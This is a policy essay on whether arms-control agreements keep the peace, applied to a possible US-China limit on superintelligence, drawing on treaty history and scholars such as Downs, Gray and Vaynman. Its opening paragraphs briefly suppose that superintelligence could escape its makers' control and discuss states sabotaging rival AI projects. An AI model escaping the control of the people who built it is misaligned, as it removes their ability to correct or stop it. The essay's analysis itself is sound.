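In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that saw it coming would have a powerful reason to attack first. The makers of such a powerful technology might also lose control of it. A government that believes superintelligence would be decisive should therefore see the race as extremely dangerous, and prefer to stop if it can be sure the other side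 will too.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It predicts that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, first through cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Because every state would know this, none could expect to succeed. On this view, an agreement would only formalise a standoff that already existed.

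The threat in the second argument may not be believable. To carry it out, a government would have to notice the decisive project in time, be able to stop it, and be willing to attack a nuclear power over something that had not happened yet. If it mistook an ordinary project for a decisive one, it could start the war it was trying to prevent. Katzke and Futerman's argument is stronger, but it depends on leaders believing that AI is both decisive and hard to control, because leaders who believe only that it is decisive will still want to win the race.

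That seems close to the American position at the end of 2026. Trump has said that the main thing in AI is to beat China, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported, on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, that he rejected global regulation. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China is probably many years behind in making chips.

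Xi's calls for cooperation are easier to make while China is behind in AI, and he has not publicly offered to limit AI training in China or admit inspectors. In 1946 and again in 1970, the Soviet Union refused a freeze that would have left it behind. Chinese leaders would presumably want to catch up before any cap took effect, and Washington wants to prevent that.

The United States already limits China's compute without an agreement by restricting which chips China can buy. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. These controls do not require China's consent, so they are much easier to adopt than a treaty. The United States could also offer to ease them in negotiations. China might accept inspections in return for better access to chips, but the United States would then give up part of its lead. An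 unequal cap, like the naval ratio of 1922, would preserve more of that lead but be harder for China to accept.

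## Do agreements prevent conflict, or follow from good relations?

If the United States and China signed a limit on AI, kept it for ten years and did not go to war, it would be hard to tell whether the agreement had helped. The two governments might have signed only because neither wanted to do what it banned, and they might have stayed at peace without it.

States choose which agreements to sign, and they mostly choose ones they already intended to keep. This *selection effect* distorts most evidence about treaties.

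### What good compliance proves

By the early 1990s several scholars had noticed that states nearly always keep their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They concluded that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means to comply, and that discussion and practical help work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They argued that states may comply because their treaties require little of them, just as a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play few wrong notes if it switches to easier music.

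They measured a treaty's difficulty by its *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model of a trade deal, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each is tempted to raise its own again while the other complies. The threat of two periods of retaliation can hold both countries to a cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't hold them to a cut of more than about 37 per cent. If nobody is willing to retaliate, states will therefore sign shallow treaties and keep them.

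The SALT agreements fit this pattern. SALT II would have let the number of missiles with several warheads grow by 40 per cent, and its limits closely matched what both countries already planned to build. The START treaty of 1991 was much deeper, but Downs and colleagues hesitated to give it full credit because the Soviet system that would have kept building weapons had disappeared. They pointed out that nobody would measure NATO's effect on Germany by comparing the country's behaviour during and after World War II.

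The naval treaty of 1922, considered unusually ambitious, had the most trouble with compliance. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each 20 per cent larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and the United States justified the excess with a disputed reading of another clause.

An invented example shows how selection can make a useless treaty look effective. Of 1,000 pairs of states, 500 are calm and 500 are hostile. Over ten years, 2 per cent of the calm pairs and 10 per cent of the hostile pairs go to war, whether or not they sign the treaty.

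| | Pairs that signed | Wars among them | Pairs that did not sign | Wars among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 400 | 8 | 100 | 2 |
| Hostile | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 500 | 18 (3.6%) | 500 | 42 (8.4%) |

The signatories go to war less than half as often as the others, even though the treaty has prevented no wars. The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Friendly states see little need to limit their forces, so if mainly hostile pairs signed, even a treaty that prevented some wars could seem to cause them.

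Testing whether agreements prevent war would require comparing pairs of states that were equally likely to fight, where some pairs signed an agreement and others failed to for a reason unrelated to the risk of war, such as a lost vote in parliament. There are too few great powers, and too few wars between them, to make this comparison.

Some studies of other agreements partly separate an agreement's effects from the conditions that produced it. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing they were to accept such commitments. After allowing for this, they found that countries that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The closest equivalent for war itself is the research on ceasefires, which found that detailed terms helped ceasefires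 last, even after allowing for how the war had gone. Both results provide little evidence about treaties between great powers in peacetime.

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 agreements since World War I to find which conditions, including great-power rivalry and demilitarised zones, are associated with success. Its findings can help negotiators design a treaty, but they can't show whether signing one made war less likely, because the study leaves out rivals that had no agreement.

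What states do after a limit ends also helps show whether it restrained them. The United States tested a banned type of missile soon after leaving the INF Treaty, and it began installing missile interceptors in Alaska two years after leaving the ABM Treaty. Both treaties had probably stopped the government from doing something it wanted to do. That is good evidence of restraint, but it doesn't show that the restraint made war less likely.

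### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the more two states want to fight, the less willing they are to limit their weapons. Arms control is therefore possible only between states for which it is unimportant. On this view, the naval treaties and the nuclear agreements since 1969 reflected the state of relations and did nothing to change it.

Dodge (2026) revives this view in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces. She argues that hostile governments use negotiations to restrain American weapons while protecting their own programmes, and that American leaders overlook this because they hope the talks themselves will improve relations. She notes that Soviet strategic nuclear weapons increased about fourfold between 1972 and 1985, while the SALT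 agreements were supposed to limit them.

The fourfold increase is a good argument against SALT, but Downs and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that both governments had chosen limits loose enough for their own plans. The American total rose as well. Dodge's case is also hard to reconcile with Gray's view that arms control is unimportant. If arms control held back American forces while Soviet forces grew, it had an important effect, even though that effect may have been harmful.

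If Gray is right, agreements should be rare when relations are tense, and those that do appear should restrain very little.

| Agreement | Relations at the time | How much it restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | Less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis | Little, apart from fallout |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, May 1972 | Détente, but the United States had just mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally | Missile defences a lot, offensive missiles little |
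| INF Treaty, December 1987 | A thaw, four years after Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks | A whole class of land-based missiles |
| START, July 1991 | The end of the Cold War | Large cuts |
| New START, April 2010 | An attempted "reset", 20 months after Russia's war with Georgia | Modest cuts |

The timing supports about half of Gray's claim. Severe tension did not make agreement impossible, and fear from the Cuban missile crisis probably helped produce the agreements of 1963. But the agreements that came soonest after a crisis were limited, and the deepest cuts came after Soviet policy had changed. The ABM Treaty is the strongest evidence against Gray, since it kept two rivals from building large missile defences for 30 years. His defenders can reply that the defences of 1972 barely worked, so neither side gave up much at first.

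Gray's paradox also leaves out the many rivals that are neither friends nor determined to fight, such as the United States and the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agreement would cut the risk of war by a tenth. For friendly states with a 1 per cent risk of war and an 80 per cent chance of signing, the expected reduction in risk is 0.08 percentage points. For states bent on war, with a 30 per cent risk but only a 2 per cent chance of signing, it is 0.06 points. For wary rivals with a 10 per cent risk and a 30 per cent chance of signing, it is 0.3 points, several times as much as for either of the others.

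### Agreements that come from doubt

Vaynman instead argues that such rivals sign agreements only when they are uncertain about each other. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign, and one that is sure its rival will behave has little need for a formal agreement. New leaders or public unrest in the rival country can make either kind of government less sure, which makes agreement more likely even if nobody knows whether the change is for the better.

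A simplified example shows why the same kind of shock can lead to very different agreements. Suppose mutual restraint with an honest rival is worth 10. A rival that cheats causes a loss of 20 under an informal understanding, 10 if the two sides exchange information, and 2 if inspectors catch the breach early. Exchanging information reduces the payoff by 1, and intensive inspection reduces it by 3.

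| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal understanding | Exchange of information | Intensive inspection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 8.0 | 6.4 | Informal understanding |
| 20% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | Exchange of information |
| 50% | −5.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | Intensive inspection |
| 90% | −17.0 | −9.0 | −3.8 | No agreement |

Vaynman calls it *hedging* when a government that used to trust its rival moves from the first row to the second and asks for a lightly monitored agreement. She calls it *risking* when a government that used to expect cheating moves from the last row to the third. That government still thinks cheating is as likely as not, but now thinks a deal is worth trying if inspectors can go in.

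Vaynman's earlier dissertation tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After allowing for other influences, leadership changes and unrest each made an agreement more likely, and the kind of monitoring depended on the two states' past relations.

Her main example of risking is the INF Treaty. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about how much inspection to demand. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had doubts too. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, meant for American policy.

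Three other cases are not between great powers. Egypt had food riots in January 1977, and Israel elected its first right-wing government that May. The two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979, with demilitarised zones and outside monitors in the Sinai, and have not fought a war since. India and Pakistan had both changed governments shortly before February 1999, when they agreed in Lahore to warn each other of missile tests. By May they were fighting in Kargil, where Pakistani soldiers had been crossing the line between the two sides since winter. Iran elected a new president in 2013 and accepted intrusive nuclear inspections two years later. The United States left that deal in 2018 and was at war with Iran by 2026.

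These cases contradict Gray's claim that hostile states can't reach serious agreements, but they don't show that the agreements kept the peace. Vaynman says she does not try to settle in her book whether arms control has benefits. Her theory suggests another way selection could mislead. A new leader such as Gorbachev may both make a treaty possible and end the rivalry, so the treaty and the peace would appear together even if neither caused the other.

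Domestic politics can also prevent an agreement. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* points out that leaders won't negotiate restraint if they expect a compromise to hurt them more at home than it helps them abroad. A weak new government may attract a rival's interest but still be too afraid of its domestic critics to sign anything.

### When a quarrel elsewhere stops the talks

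Governments sometimes deliberately tie a narrow agreement to the wider relationship. In February 1969 President Nixon told his cabinet that arms talks with the Soviet Union should not go ahead separately from problems such as Vietnam and the Middle East. Kissinger called this *linkage*. The Soviet Union had been ready to start talks on long-range missiles in January, but the talks did not open until November.

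Linkage did not get Nixon what he most wanted, because Moscow never forced North Vietnam to accept American terms. The Soviet Union could have used linkage itself in May 1972 by cancelling the Moscow summit after Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours two weeks beforehand. Brezhnev received him anyway because he decided that the arms agreements and better relations with the West mattered more.

In 1974 the US Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration, mainly for Jews. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

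Downs and colleagues mention linkage as a way to enforce a treaty without a court. A state that would lose trade or other agreements by cheating has more reason to comply. But linkage also means that a dispute over one agreement can disrupt the others. Suppose two rivals have five agreements, and each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious dispute in a given year. If a dispute over one suspends all five, the chance of losing them all that year is 41 per cent. Each agreement would be as safe as it was on its own only if the fear of losing all five cut the chance of a dispute over each from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

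China also uses talks in this way. When it cancelled military meetings with the United States over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, it also suspended talks on climate change and illegal drugs. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries had held those talks only once, in November 2023, so China gave up little by stopping them. Washington lost more, because it wanted to know why China was building so many weapons. Chatham House (2026) reports that China's nuclear arsenal is estimated to have doubled between 2020 and 2025.

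Both sides lost more when Russia suspended New START in February 2023. Putin said it was absurd for the United States to ask to inspect Russian nuclear bases when, he claimed, Western specialists had helped Ukraine attack them with drones. This was partly an excuse, because Russia had already blocked inspections the previous August, citing travel restrictions. But a country at war has stronger reasons to keep out inspectors from its enemy's main supporter.

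Russia still largely kept to the treaty's limits and continued to warn the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It withheld the inspections and data that Washington wanted and kept the arrangements that also protected Russia from an arms race or a false alarm. Negotiators can't prevent a government from holding up talks over other disputes, but they can rely on measures that each side would want to continue during a quarrel, and on limits that each can check from outside the other's territory.

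### Whether small agreements build trust

Supporters of narrow agreements often hope that these will improve relations more generally, as each side sees the other keep a promise, officials learn to work together, and the next agreement becomes easier. In 2010 Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador, told the Senate that relations with Russia had improved substantially and that New START had been "a major driver of that improvement".

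Dodge replies that Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine a year after the two countries had extended New START. Those events show that the improvement in relations did not last, but they don't show that it never happened. Russia did vote for new UN sanctions on Iran in June 2010, two months after signing the treaty. But President Obama had begun his "reset" with Russia in early 2009, before there was a treaty text, so better relations may have produced both the treaty and the vote.

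The late 1980s provide stronger evidence. In Stockholm in September 1986, 35 countries agreed to give notice of large military exercises in Europe and to allow inspections at short notice. The Soviet Union had never before accepted such inspections on its own territory. In August 1987, American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk. The INF Treaty, which went much further, followed that December, and START later borrowed and extended many of its procedures. Each agreement gave the American and Soviet militaries practice at admitting foreign inspectors without losing important secrets.

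Gorbachev wanted all of these agreements, so the first did not necessarily cause the later ones. Still, his generals were sceptical, and an inspection that did no harm gave him a useful argument to make to them. A method of checking compliance seems to have carried over from one agreement to the next, which is more limited than friendship but more useful to a negotiator.

Nuclear cooperation may also have built trust between Argentina and Brazil. From 1985, when both had recently returned to civilian rule, their presidents issued joint declarations on nuclear policy and visited each other's secret enrichment plants. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. The two countries have become close partners, although the end of military rule probably did more for their relationship than the inspections did.

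The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked in nearly the opposite way. The US and Soviet navies kept meeting after détente had collapsed, but their cooperation did not visibly help revive it. RAND's study of relations with China and Russia also found little evidence that cooperation on one issue spreads to others.

Negotiations can even damage trust. Winston Churchill complained in 1932 that years of disarmament talks had made countries more suspicious by focusing leaders' attention on how their weapons compared. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that people often treat talks as a sign of cooperation when the participants are really looking for an advantage. An agreement can also damage trust if one side breaks it. Five years of argument over a Russian missile banned by the INF Treaty left Washington with less confidence in Moscow than it might have had without the treaty, though the dispute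 also gave Washington an accurate warning about what Russia was building.

### Easy to sign, and worth signing

This complicates the view that work on flashpoints and technologies is more tractable than work on general relations. Governments have signed many conduct rules and narrow arms limits, but they sign most easily when an agreement requires little of them, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much safer anyone became.

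Suppose a conduct rule has a 60 per cent chance of adoption and seems to cut the risk of war by 2 per cent, while a limit on a dangerous weapon has a 10 per cent chance of adoption and would cut the risk by 20 per cent. The expected reduction is then 1.2 per cent for the rule and 2 per cent for the limit. If three-quarters of the restraint credited to the rule would have happened anyway, its expected reduction falls to 0.3 per cent. The same correction applies to declarations of friendship, which are even easier to sign. Settling a dispute such as Taiwan could remove a large share of the danger, but a settlement is so unlikely that even a very good plan for one may have little expected value.

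Because narrow agreements depend on the wider relationship, work on general relations also deserves some credit that a direct comparison leaves out. If a thaw raised the chance of that weapons limit from 10 to 30 per cent, it would cut the expected risk by 4 per cent through the limit alone. But a thaw is hard to produce. If Vaynman is right, the best openings often come from elections, successions and riots that no diplomat planned, and they may not last long.

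When relations are bad, one of the more useful things negotiators and researchers can do is prepare terms and methods of inspection for a later agreement. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up all their land-based medium-range missiles. Several of his officials expected Moscow to refuse, and it did. Moscow accepted six years later under Mikhail Gorbachev, whom hardly anyone in Washington had heard of in 1981.
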